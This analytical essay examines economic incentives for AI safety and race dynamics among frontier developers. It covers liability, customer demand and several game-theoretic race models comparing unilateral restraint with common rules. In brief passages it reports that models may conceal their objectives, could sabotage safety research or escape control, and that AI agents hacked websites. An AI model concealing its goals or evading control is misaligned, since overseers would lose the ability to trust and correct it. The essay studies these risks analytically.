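The episode is weaker evidence about safety arguments. The directors gave the staff almost no explanation, so employees had no safety argument to accept or reject. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. The employees may also have had motives other than money, since many were loyal to Altman or furious at the board's silence. A board that explained a specific danger and asked for a three-month delay might fare better.

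When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26 percent of a new public benefit corporation, and Microsoft took about 27 percent. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. Under an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security. On paper, this goes further than Anthropic's balancing duty. But the foundation and the company started with nearly the same board members, and the foundation's wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's share price, whereas Anthropic's trust holds stock with no economic rights. Neither structure would prevent another staff revolt.

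Sam Altman has cited OpenAI's structure to explain why the company can wait to go public. In September 2026 he ruled out a sale of shares that year, saying that "given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment". Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, also quotes him on the need for decisions that are "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026) reports that he called the risk of human extinction from AI unacceptable but, when asked about a 10 percent chance of it, said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate.

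Ma cites a June report that OpenAI was already leaning towards delaying its public share sale, largely because SpaceX's shares had jumped and then tumbled after its own. A safety argument needs little force to support a decision that a company is already moving towards for market reasons. Postponing a share sale also does not slow model development, though it does spare OpenAI's managers, for a while, from answering to public shareholders every quarter.

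### Recruits and the race to the top

Competition can also reward companies for being careful. In the race to the top, for example, recruits tell rival companies which practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Companies can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses can help the public oversee the industry. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also produces a race to the bottom, and presents his approach as a way to counteract it.

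Whether a rival copies a practice probably depends on its cost. Karpf mentions that competitors offer top engineers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. If a company values such an engineer at $100 million, a practice that attracts ten of them is worth $1 billion, more than enough to pay for a team of outside evaluators. A three-month delay that costs $8 billion would have to attract eighty engineers to break even. Competition for recruits can therefore spread practices that are cheap by a frontier developer's standards, but it is unlikely to lead rivals to accept long delays. Even Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety, dropped an earlier pledge to pause.

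Amodei also admits a difficulty in his strategy. Anthropic can do more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the company's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it does not.

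Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic, by competing for the lead, encourages rivals to build superintelligence sooner as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate for superintelligence, so he thinks this is a poor trade, especially since Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still raise its rivals' standards. The disagreement is about how much time the industry loses because Anthropic is at the front and how much danger its example removes, and nobody has measured either. Amodei's evidence about recruits bears only on the danger removed.

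The recruits' testimony may also be less reliable than it sounds. Mowshowitz suspects that job candidates at Anthropic may praise a safety practice because they think the company will like the answer. Rivals would then overestimate how much researchers care about the practice. He still thinks the effects are usually good, because the mistake would lead rivals to adopt more safety practices.

### Letters and resignations

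Employees can put pressure on their own companies as well as choose between them. Their best-known effort in 2026 was *Pacing the Frontier*, the July appeal to the US government. The signatories did not threaten to leave if their employers refused to slow down. They saw competitive pressure as the obstacle to slowing down, so demanding that one company do it alone would have made little sense.

In their 2023 letter, OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave because Microsoft had promised them jobs doing the same work. Staff who want their company to slow down, by contrast, have fewer places to go, since most employers that would match their pay are racing too. They can move to a more careful developer, if they think there is one, or leave frontier research.

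Some staff have left. In early September, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI resigned publicly and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Four days later, Amodei published his call for a slowdown and committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. That same week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering a slowdown of its most advanced work. The timing is consistent with a response to pressure from staff, but the executives may also have been reacting to incidents that summer in which AI agents hacked websites, and nobody outside the companies can separate the two causes.

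Employees who hold equity stand to lose money if they resign or protest. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares. OpenAI dropped the condition after Vox reported on it. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, and Mills reports that current employees of AI companies have invited him to speak about safety. He describes constant argument inside the companies about whether they should stop and whether they are "the good guys".

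After a company goes public, its staff can see every day what a delay does to their savings, which may make them less willing to support one. But once they are free to sell their shares, they can turn them into money that no longer depends on how fast the company moves, and those who have sold can afford to resign.

### Why business customers pay for safer models

Customers sometimes punish a company for restricting how its products are used. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The company has warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

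Most business customers, by contrast, want a model that avoids mistakes that could hurt their business. If a travel agency's chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings, the agency will lose customers or pay a penalty, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes what happens when several such businesses compete and all buy from a single AI provider.

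The game has four stages. The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each business then bargains with the provider over the fee. Next, each business decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and finally the businesses compete for consumers. The cost to a business of each unit that it sells, apart from the fee, is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety training and k is the training that the business adds, both measured in examples. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general training carries over to the particular business. The parameter a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents when training is minimal. The exponent β describes how quickly further training reduces accidents. Larger penalties for accidents raise b, which gives every business a reason to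 buy more safety.

A business with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can charge less and take customers from its rivals. The business counts those customers as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when they move from one company to another. Each business therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Under Tsoy's formulas, with five businesses, moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, the level of safety training is about 53 percent above the level that would maximise total profit.

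But competition also reduces each business's sales and profits, so each business has less to gain from cutting its unit costs. Under the same assumptions, increasing the number of businesses from two to five lowers the actual level of safety training by about 17 percent, if the businesses still add some training of their own. Competition can therefore raise safety above the level a cartel would choose and still leave it lower than with fewer competitors.

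In the main version of the model, the provider has a weaker incentive than its customers because it does not pay for accidents and benefits from safety only through higher fees. If it can capture half of the gain when bargaining over a subscription, it acts as though safety were worth half as much. With ρ at 0.5, it then supplies only a quarter of the training examples that would be best for the industry. As long as the businesses are still adding their own training, they make up the shortfall, but at a higher total cost. They would all be better off paying the provider to do more, but none has a reason to pay for its competitors' benefit.

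Tsoy's results give some support to the idea of a race to the top, because they show how ordinary competition can fund safety without any appeal to conscience. However, the main model has only one AI provider, and the competition is among businesses such as travel agencies, so it cannot show whether rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic makes either of them more careful. Tsoy also limits the analysis to smaller, more frequent errors and leaves out catastrophic risks.

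### Harms that never reach the customer's bill

In Tsoy's model, a harm counts only if it costs the business that uses the AI something, such as a lost customer or a fine. Many harms don't meet this condition. For example, if someone uses a model to attack a hospital, a travel agency that uses the same model loses nothing. Other harms may occur before there is anything to sell, when no customer can reward the company for preventing them. Anthropic told investors that its models increasingly write its code and carry out its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine this work or introduce flaws into future models.

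Customers also have trouble telling a safe model from one that only appears safe. They can count a chatbot's wrong answers, but they cannot easily tell whether an agent that follows instructions today would still do so if it had a chance to escape control. Anthropic has warned that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline as a result. If concealment improves, a developer could satisfy customers with a model that behaves well where they can observe it, without solving the alignment problem.

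Liability can make a developer pay for harm to strangers. Mills reports that some people who expect a safe future for AI, including President Trump, cite the threat of civil or criminal liability. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim can claim damages from a company that failed to take reasonable care. This gives the company a reason to prevent accidents even if its customers do not notice them. Liability works best when the victim can prove who caused the harm and the company can pay for it.

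The second condition fails for very large harms. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion creates a 1 percent risk of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the developer's own expected loss is at most $15 billion. A safety measure that halves the risk would reduce the expected damage by $500 billion but the developer's own expected loss by at most $7.5 billion. If the measure costs $20 billion, a developer that considers only its own finances will reject it, even though its expected benefit is twenty-five times its cost. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Liability could not be enforced at all after human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

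Compulsory insurance could correct this, because insurers would charge riskier developers more before anything went wrong. But Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Amodei opposes any law that would weaken existing liability rules, but he does not think liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz also thinks liability is not enough, arguing that the incentives do not line up. Some proposals in Congress would make developers liable for more of the harm their models do, but claimants still could not collect more than a developer and its insurers have.

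The financial reward for safety is therefore strongest for frequent, visible failures that hurt the buyer, such as a chatbot's bad advice. It is weaker for a hacking incident that hurts another company, where the developer may face a lawsuit and bad publicity. It is weakest for rare catastrophes. If one developer halves its contribution to the risk of such a catastrophe and raises its prices to cover the cost, a business can save the full price difference by buying from a cheaper rival, and its purchase has almost no effect on the danger it faces.

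## Race models: what one developer's restraint buys

A careful developer may lose customers to a cheaper rival, but it might accept that loss if its restraint made a catastrophe much less likely. Several researchers have used mathematical models of technology races to estimate this benefit. The inputs are largely guesses, so the estimates are less informative than the reasons they rise or fall.

### A lead divided by enmity

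*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n developers racing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

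Each developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a developer does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the developers know one another's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.5. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety then equals its lead divided by enmity, which is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

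The formula follows from the runner-up's options. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety below 0.2. Winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.2, while losing is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the runner-up has no reason to try. If the leader chose 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety just under 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 from losing. The leader therefore cannot go above 0.4 without giving the runner-up a reason to compete. The winner takes no precautions when there is no lead, and can be completely safe when its lead is 0.5 or more.

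Under the same payoffs, if the leader publicly commits to more caution than its lead allows, the runner-up overtakes it with a safety level only slightly more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader commits to 0.5, the winner's safety falls from 0.4 to about 0.3. If the leader commits to complete safety, the winner's safety rises to almost 0.8, because the runner-up can then win while giving up little safety.

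A third developer can reverse this gain. Suppose it is 0.1 behind the runner-up. Once the leader has committed to complete safety, the other two race each other, and the one in front can stay ahead only if its safety is at most 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The leader's restraint, which doubles safety when there is only one rival, therefore halves it when a second rival is close behind the first.

Lower enmity between developers means that a given lead supports more safety. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the race model a pledge by all developers to give away part of any enormous profits. If the developers pledge half, and value the chosen causes as highly as their own profits, enmity in effect falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A lead of 0.2 then supports a safety level of 0.8. The benefit is smaller if the developers care less about the causes.

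### Why more rivals and more information add danger

The table below shows the probability of disaster, calculated from the 2013 formulas, for a race in which losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) and the most capable developer possible has an advantage three times as large as the disadvantage of complete safety (μ = 3).

| What each developer knows | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
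| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's capability | 30% | 54% |

Extra developers add danger partly because they make a close finish more likely. Going from two developers to five cuts the average gap between first and second from 1 to 0.5. When nobody knows who is ahead, extra developers also give each one less reason to be careful, because a developer with a one in five chance of winning expects its own carelessness to matter only one time in five.

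However, adding developers can lower the risk if each knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak developers take large risks, and a weak developer is unlikely to win in a large field. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two developers to five lowers the risk from 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

Information adds danger because it lets developers see when a race is close. Developers that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, all choose the same level of safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions whenever a rival is near. A developer that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but it wins only if all the others are weak too, which happens less often than a rival being close behind the leader.

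This result depends partly on the assumption that the slightest advantage decides the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* lets luck affect the outcome. Rivals that learn one another's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they are close. In its model, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also departs from the 2013 result, because hidden capabilities make a slow pace harder to sustain in its model.

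A safety warning also gives rivals information they can use. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The disclosure helped defenders repair the flaws, but it also showed competitors what Anthropic could build. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a developer that has proof of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. A rival that sees the warning learns that the danger is real, which is a reason to go slowly, but also suspects that the sender is far advanced, which is a reason to hurry. Advanced developers lose most when a rival hurries, so they keep quiet more often than others.

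In an example with invented numbers, 60 percent of the developers that find such a danger are advanced. The rival gains from speeding up only if more than half of the developers that publish a warning are advanced. If the rival speeds up after a warning, the developer that published it loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it is not. Publishing is worth 3.5 before expenses. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings, and advanced developers publish two thirds as often as the others. A subsidy that raises the value of publishing by a fifth also raises the number of warnings by a fifth, but the rival then speeds up after 60 percent of them.

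Ding does not conclude that developers should keep dangers secret. If a developer's only reward for publishing a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it publishes only when the resulting repairs reduce that risk by more than the rival's haste increases it. If the developer also gains something else, such as a subsidy, it may publish even when doing so raises the overall risk.

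### The price of one more month

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the race does not unfold over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats every developer's research as a source of danger and measures the race in months. The race covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses top human experts in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the developer chooses a share for capability research that stays the same throughout the race.

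Danger is modeled as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard over the takeoff period adds up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a total of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 percent.

Delay gives developers more time to learn about safety, and in Gan's baseline a year of learning cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. But delay also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add danger, so racing developers would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to.

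Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one more month the value of a month, V. At the racing pace, V is 8.3 percent, so a month's delay by every developer would lower the total hazard by 0.083. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 73 percent.

A developer accepts another month of delay only if V is large enough. Gan calls the smallest sufficient value the hurdle. Under a common rule, all developers finish a month later, so nobody's chance of winning changes. Their only loss is that the rewards arrive later, which reduces their present value by the monthly discount rate, r, so the hurdle is r.

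A developer that slows down alone, in a race with N developers, faces a different calculation:

1. Its delay makes only its own research safer. That research creates one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the delay saves V/N.
2. Its rewards arrive a month later, which costs r.
3. Its chance of winning falls. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how strongly the market rewards an early finish. The symbol π is the share of the industry's total value that goes only to the winner. For a developer level with its rivals, a month's delay costs κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected reward.

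It accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle for a racing developer:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan's baseline has three developers, with r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. A month's delay lowers a developer's chance of winning from 33.3 to 31.7 percent, which reduces its expected reward by about 2.5 percent. The safety gain it requires to accept the delay is 3 × 0.25 percent plus 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, the required gain is 0.25 percent. A racing developer therefore requires 33 times as large a safety gain for the same delay.

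Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the 8.3 percent. The externality adds 0.5 points, because each developer ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest to finish first. The table shows the result for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
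| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

A rule that can delay takeoff by at most a year achieves 28 of the 69 points that a rule with no time limit achieves. With Gan's inputs, an extra year would help greatly, as Amodei says, but making the risk very small would take far longer, as Lifland says.

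The share of the danger attributed to competition for the prize depends on whether the contest is removed before or after developers are made to count all the hazard from their own research. Removing the contest first, as in the last row, closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If developers first had to count all the hazard, the probability would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest would then close only 39 percent of the original gap. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. Competition and uncounted hazard strengthen each other, because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates needs only a small reward to speed up.

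### One developer slows down alone

Gan also holds one developer at a slow pace and lets the other two choose their best response. The table compares the result with the outcome under a rule that sets the same pace for all three.

| Careful developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe, one developer slows | Catastrophe, all slow | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
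| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one developer nearly stops its capability research, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, just over a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. A common rule limited to 12 months' delay lowers the probability further, to 47 percent, although it requires far less of each company.

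Restraint by one developer is not futile in the sense that rivals undo whatever it achieves, because Gan's baseline shows a reduction in risk. That reduction does not depend on the rivals slowing down. If both stayed at 50 percent, Gan's formula would still give about 61 percent, and if they moved all their compute except the safety share into capability research, it would give about 68 percent. Restraint could still be called futile in the sense that the race remains very dangerous, since even the baseline risk of 57 percent is worse than even odds.

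These figures leave out the main mechanism of the selection argument, which is that customers and capital move to faster companies. In Gan's model, the careful developer keeps its compute and its rivals gain none. In the extreme case, two enlarged rivals would create as much danger as three developers did before, the probability would return to 75 percent, and the careful developer would have achieved nothing. The benefit of restraint therefore depends on how much of a careful developer's capital its rivals can absorb before takeoff ends, which cannot be determined from the model.

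A developer that restrains itself this much needs 69 months to finish, while its rivals need about 20, so its chance of winning falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff falls by about a fifth, even though Gan's formula includes the benefit it gets from a lower risk of catastrophe. Each rival's payoff roughly doubles. Under a common rule, everyone's payoff more than triples, so a purely selfish developer could sincerely want the rule and still refuse to restrain itself before the others do.

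A developer would also be tempted to break the rule. If one of the three returned to 50 percent while the others kept to the common pace, its payoff would rise by about 40 percent and the probability of catastrophe from 6 to 39 percent. Gan therefore expects voluntary pledges on speed to fail, and expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that sets no limit on speed.

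When one developer slows down, its rivals may slow down, speed up or not respond. Each rival becomes more likely to win, which gives it more to lose in a catastrophe, but a head start also makes more difference to its chances. Near the racing pace, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each developer keeps regardless of who wins, where N is the number of developers. For three developers the threshold is 3, which is exactly the ratio in Gan's baseline, so a little restraint gets no response. For five developers the threshold is 15, and with a smaller prize rivals would respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

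### If every developer published its findings

Gan finds one other arrangement that slows developers to the common pace, in which they all publish every finding about capabilities immediately. They would then share a single frontier, so speed would no longer affect who wins. Each developer's research would also move all of them towards the end of takeoff and add to the danger they all face. A developer deciding whether to contribute more would therefore weigh the whole extra hazard against the whole gain in time, and its hurdle would fall to r.

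This is consistent with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because developers receive different information in the two models. In the 2013 model, they learn who is ahead and can close the gap only by cutting corners. In Gan's, they receive the findings themselves, which eliminates the lead.

Real publication falls short of this ideal. A company that publishes its findings after six months keeps a six-month head start, and one that holds some research back has a private reason to speed up again. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model, can also read what a company publishes. The arrangement is not self-enforcing, because each company would do best by reading the others' findings and hiding its own. A company that published alone would lose its lead without slowing the others down.

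### How many developers there are

Additional developers make Gan's race faster. If the number of developers doesn't change the danger at any given common pace, the hurdle is 5.0 percent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. Two developers put 11 percent of their compute into capability research and run a 53 percent risk of catastrophe, while four put in 95 percent, the most they can, which raises the risk to 81 percent.

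That assumption may understate the risk when there are many developers, because another company training powerful models may be another source of danger. If each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard, each company may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) It assumes that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, which companies divide between speed and safety. When more companies share the pool, a larger portion goes to speed. In Gan's model, by contrast, each newcomer brings its own compute. A crowded race is more dangerous in both models and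 in most versions of the 2013 one, so this conclusion seems more reliable than any of the percentages.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of companies above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns negative for a company, but the companies race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that this is because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number, they can also make it safer, because companies can afford both speed and precautions, but above it they make it more dangerous.

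This model is more favorable to unilateral restraint than Gan's. If a company can convince its rivals that it will invest more in safety and move more slowly, they should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. But convincing them is difficult because they cannot easily tell a lasting commitment from a temporary one. Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that companies may support common rules because the rules would relieve the pressure on all of them. A company that is still racing may therefore be sincere in asking for regulation, even if it is acting out of self-interest, which bears on Sacks's dare to the companies to slow down first.

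*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much gloomier. It describes a "suicide region" in which companies deploy AI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. A greater danger enlarges this region, which contradicts Grace's example, where a high enough risk makes holding back the better choice. The result depends on the winner taking almost the entire prize. A company that can still profit well from second place has more reason to wait.

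### What the numbers rest on

Gan took the main inputs from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk and the three companies all come from a single passage, which gives them "for the sake of example", and Gan does not present them as estimates either. The 57 percent for unilateral restraint therefore follows from assumptions about takeoff and is not a forecast.

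Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, then chose κ, the strength of the contest, to make that their best choice. At that pace, discounting and the externality justify a hurdle of only 0.75 percent, so the contest had to account for the other 7.5 percentage points. The model therefore shows how strong competitive pressure would have to be to explain such a race, but it cannot establish that real pressure is that strong. If real companies also race for other reasons, for instance because they think the danger is small or because better models bring in revenue straight away, this method overstates the contest's effect.

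When Gan repeated the exercise with a lower risk at full speed, 25 percent, the racing hurdle fell to 1.7 percent a month. That is about seven times the common rule's hurdle, compared with 33 times in the baseline. The common rule brings the risk down to 3.8 percent. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 44 percent of the gap and the externality explains the rest. At this level of risk, making developers pay for the risks they impose on one another would achieve more, relative to weakening competition, than it would in the baseline.

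Takeoff may also be faster than Gan assumes. If it takes less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes 50 percent the best choice. With κ at its baseline value and a takeoff of 9 or 12 months, developers put 95 percent of their compute into capability research. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so moving through them quickly avoids more exposure, and a month's delay is worth less.

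The baseline fixes safety spending at 5 percent, although a real company could respond to danger by spending more on safety instead of slowing down. When Gan requires all three developers to spend 25 percent on safety, they race faster, putting all their remaining compute into capability research, but the risk still falls from 75 to 54 percent. That is slightly lower than the 57 percent reached when one developer almost stops. Better safety research has a similar effect. If developers learned 25 percent more from each month of it, the risk at the old pace would be 63 percent, but they speed up and end at 66, losing about a quarter of the gain.

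The common rule in Gan's model maximises only the developers' joint payoff, so it ignores the public's losses in a catastrophe and customers' gains from better AI. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does. If the finished systems remained hard to control, delay might be worth more or less than Gan calculates, depending on whether safety research during takeoff still helped afterwards.

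Finally, the developers in this model choose a pace once and keep it. None can slow down for a month, watch what its rivals do and speed up again if they don't follow. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) observe in *Racing to Ruin* that the 2013 model has the same limitation, because its developers all choose their safety levels at the same time. A developer that could speed up again would risk much less by slowing down first than one that had to finish 49 months behind.

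## When rivals slow down in their own interest

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but said it was very hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". Fudenberg and Koh, who quote both men, ask whether rivals could slow down without such an agreement.

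### A safety threshold that moves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the two economists published in September 2026, models two developers that care only about profit. Unlike Gan's developers, each can choose at any moment how fast its capability grows, from zero (a pause) to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and of the institutions that deal with AI, rises at a fixed rate g, a fraction of full speed. There is no danger while both developers stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable one is above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because systems above the threshold stay dangerous until it catches up.

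A developer's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a lower rate, β, as its rival's rises. If both developers race at full speed, each one's profit grows at α − β. If both pace, moving at the threshold's speed, g, each one's profit grows at g(α − β).

Suppose g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04 a year. Racing together then brings 4 percent growth and pacing together brings 2 percent. If racing also carries a constant hazard, λ, it gains each developer 2 points of growth and costs it λ. Pacing together pays more once λ exceeds 0.02 a year, or in general when

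λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

This comparison shows which outcome the two would pick if they could pick together. What each does when it chooses alone depends on two cutoffs, which the paper derives in its main theorem. The lower cutoff turns out to equal the value above, (1 − g)(α − β), and it marks where pacing becomes an equilibrium. Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α. (If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the theorem uses the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

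If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, both invented values, the cutoffs are 2 and 5 percent a year. The table shows the value of each joint outcome, in years of current profit, to a developer that discounts the future at 10 percent a year.

| Yearly hazard of racing | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 3% | 12.5 | 11.1 | Either |
| 6% | 12.5 | 8.3 | Pacing, but not racing |

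At 1 percent, no understanding between the two developers can last, because neither would settle for 12.5 when racing guarantees it at least 14.3. That minimum holds whatever the rival does, since a slower rival takes less of the developer's profit and leaves the danger unchanged.

At 3 percent, both developers would rather pace, but each will do so only if the other does. If a developer with a small lead slows to the threshold's rate while its rival keeps racing, it avoids the danger only until the rival catches up. Meanwhile, it gives up growth at the full rate α because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. In one of the paper's numerical examples, such a slowdown leaves the leader 1.5 percent worse off than racing. A developer that is level with a racing rival gains even less by slowing down, because the danger depends only on whoever is ahead.

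At 6 percent, a leader gains from prioritizing safety for a time even if its rival never slows down, so racing no matter what happens is no longer an equilibrium.

In the paper's construction of pacing, the leader gives up its lead. The developer behind keeps racing, which adds no danger, while the leader waits. Once they are level, both move at the threshold's rate. Carlsmith's leader also uses up its lead, but then has no lead left to let it be careful, whereas here the leader gets a careful rival in exchange. Pacing can also rest on the threat that if either developer stops pacing, both will race forever. When the hazard is below the upper cutoff, this threat is credible, and it sustains pacing whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing.

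### Why self-interest may not be enough

Two purely selfish developers who would have paced had they started at the threshold may prefer to keep racing if they are already above it. To pace, they would first have to pause until safety catches up, with no growth and the risk still present. With the numbers above and a 3 percent hazard, the pause is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about 2.6 years. At 6 percent, the limit is about 6.9 years. Amodei thinks a delay of a year or two would help greatly, and that fits within either limit, but Lifland thinks many years are necessary, which might be too long.

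The danger also has to be large compared with the growth that speed brings, and 4 percent a year is slow growth for this industry. If every yearly rate in the example were ten times as high, racing together would raise profits by about 49 percent a year, and the cutoffs would be hazards of 0.2 and 0.5, or an 18 percent and a 39 percent chance of disaster each year. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026, though capability was not the only reason. A danger that would horrify the public could therefore be too small to make profit-seeking developers slow down. This is a serious point in favour of the futility view, and it holds even if everyone judges the risk correctly.

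Faster safety research would lower the cutoffs instead. If the threshold rose at three quarters of full speed, the original cutoffs of 2 and 5 percent would fall to 1 and 2.5 percent, because pacing would sacrifice less growth. In Gan's model, developers responded to better safety research by speeding up, which offset part of its benefit. Here, a developer that keeps level with the threshold also speeds up when research improves, but it runs no extra risk.

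The paper counts a disaster only as lost profit, and notes that developers that gave any weight to the public's losses would slow down at lower hazards. Its assumption that both developers know exactly where the threshold is seems harder to accept. In practice they disagree about it, and each could sincerely believe that its own next model was still on the safe side. The threshold also rises at the same rate however much the developers spend on safety, so the paper cannot show what happens when one of them cuts that budget.

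### Models that rivals cannot see

A developer usually has stronger models in its laboratory than on the market. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. Rivals learn of the capability only at deployment, so a developer that secretly returns to full speed can build a lead for the whole lag before its rival responds. If the lag is a year and g is 0.5, the lead is worth half a year of full-speed work, and the developer keeps it even if the rival races from then on.

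Pacing fails at any lag when the danger is low and survives any lag when the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, it survives only up to a maximum lag. That maximum is about 4.8 years in the example with a 3 percent hazard, but just under six months if all the yearly rates are ten times as high. Mutual restraint therefore requires less secrecy the faster AI develops. A developer may gain by committing to reveal its progress early, for instance through outside evaluators who work inside the company.

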